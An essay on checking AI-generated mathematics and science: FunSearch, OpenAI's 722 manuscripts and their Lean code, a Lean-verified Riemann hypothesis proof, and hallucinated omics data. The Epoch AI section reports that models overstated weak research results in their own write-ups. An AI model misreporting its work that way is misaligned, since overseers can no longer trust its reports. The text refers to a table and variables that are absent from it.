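Mathematics has checks that never accept a false answer. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, was an early system that used such a check to filter a language model's inventions. The model wrote short programs, and a separate evaluator ran them, discarded any that failed or gave an invalid answer, and scored the rest. The system then put some of the best programs into the next prompt for the model to improve.

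One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem in eight dimensions. Each point has eight coordinates, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible with no three in a line. Three different points are in a line if their coordinates in every position add up to a multiple of 3. The 2⁸, or 256, points made only of 0s and 1s satisfy this rule. The largest previously known collection had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that produced one with 512.

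Such an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Any two points have exactly one third point that would complete a line. A computer can check a collection of 512 points by working out the third point for each of its 130,816 pairs and confirming that that point is not in the collection. The evaluator never accepts an invalid collection, so the language model can be wrong most of the time as long as it occasionally writes a good program.

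### A release of 722 manuscripts

By 2026 language models were producing full proofs. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the released results cover about 9% of them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most problems needed only one prompt. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

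The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. These are hallucinations in the ordinary sense, since they looked like proofs and were wrong. But a sign error is one of the most common mistakes in human mathematics, and it is not evidence that the model left its training distribution. The correct manuscripts also offered new results, so the errors do not show that these three went further beyond the training data than the others.

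About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn manuscripts did not. For a statement written in Lean, f is close to zero. The remaining risk is that the Lean statement may differ from the one in the manuscript, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem might seem to be

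aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3

but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement is therefore false, although the real theorem is true. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof of it. A slip that made a statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because a proof could then pass.

In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code (13%) have code that does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem. For these results, the Lean check supports only part of the manuscript, and readers have to check the rest another way.

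Long definitions make statements harder to compare. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, where defining the theorem's terms alone takes about 5,600 lines of code. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works. A wrong definition would often make the theorem false, as the zero did in Fermat's case.

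In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", with or without Lean. They worry that people will formalise mathematics too hastily, which they think could do lasting damage.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

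The Riemann hypothesis itself appears many times in any large corpus, but the proof was new. The usual link between newness and falsehood is reversed here, because the many attempted proofs published since 1859 were all wrong. A model that copied one from its corpus would have produced a falsehood, so a correct proof showed that the model had gone beyond its data. Let D mean that a model's proof is new to the corpus and H that it is false. P(H | not D) is then 1, so the likelihood ratio P(H | D) / P(H | not D) cannot be more than 1, and a false proof was no evidence that the model had gone beyond its data.

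This does not show that the proof was outside the source distribution. The mathematicians whose work is in the corpus were still working on the problem, and they might have found the same argument eventually. The result was also "obvious" in Uzunoglu and colleagues' terms, because the axioms of mathematics already settled it.

### Research that reports on itself

Models do less well at some other kinds of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a new method for training AI. The models had to find a method that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They had not seen the paper on that method.

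Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result with 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, and the article's subtitle summarizes the answer as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Two newer models, which had the human method in their training data, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

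Falsehood and valuable novelty did not rise together in this test, since the models made inflated claims about methods that contributed little. The test compares the models with only one human method, and Owen and Bye call the results early, so it provides little evidence about AI research in general. But it does show why a model's own report is a poor check on whether it succeeded. If a model describes its failures as favourably as its successes, s and f are equal, and its report of a success doesn't change the odds that the success is real. Epoch AI could tell the difference because it measured the gains itself.

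### Invented data as evidence

In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, Burger (2026) discusses models that generate measurements of genes, proteins and other molecules, and describes hallucinated data as "too original to be realistic". This is a version of the departure reading. Burger argues that a model that only predicts can give the average answer, but a model that generates has to explore the whole distribution, including its unusual parts. As outputs move further from the average, creativity turns into hallucination, with no clear boundary between them.

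The argument correctly explains why generated data include strange cases, but a value can be far from the average and still belong to the distribution. In a bell curve, about one value in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the centre, so a model that produces such values at that rate is copying its source faithfully. Only a higher rate would suggest that the model has left the distribution. Evidence can also be false when nothing about the data is unusual, as when a model invents a patient with typical measurements and a researcher counts that patient as real.

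Burger's practical advice does not depend on this argument. Using generated output as a hypothesis is fairly safe, because a later experiment will test it. A hallucinated drug candidate may waste time and money, but it will fail in the laboratory. Using generated data in place of measurements is riskier, because the hallucination then becomes part of the check. If 1% of proposed biological effects are real and invented data raise the false acceptance rate from 0.5% to 5%, the share of accepted effects that are real falls from 62% to 14%, as in the table of checks above.

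The damage can be hard to see. Burger told ScienceAlert (Öz, *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, 2026) that the usual problem is real data that a model has distorted somewhere in a long chain of processing. For example, according to *From descriptive to generative*, a model that fills the gaps often found in maps of gene activity in tissue may add signals that have no biological cause. AlphaFold 3 similarly sometimes predicts a definite structure for parts of a protein that have none, but its low confidence scores can alert researchers.

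Invented records do not always lead to wrong conclusions. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* examined synthetic patient data based on 12 large datasets. Hallucinations were often very common, but in most cases they hardly affected models trained on the data to predict patient outcomes. A prediction model depends on patterns across thousands of records, so many false records may do little harm if the overall patterns remain correct, but correct overall patterns do not make a claim about one gene or one patient reliable.

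When asked, Burger said that a hallucination could lead to a real discovery, and compared this to a lucky accident in the laboratory. Researchers would have to test either result just as thoroughly.
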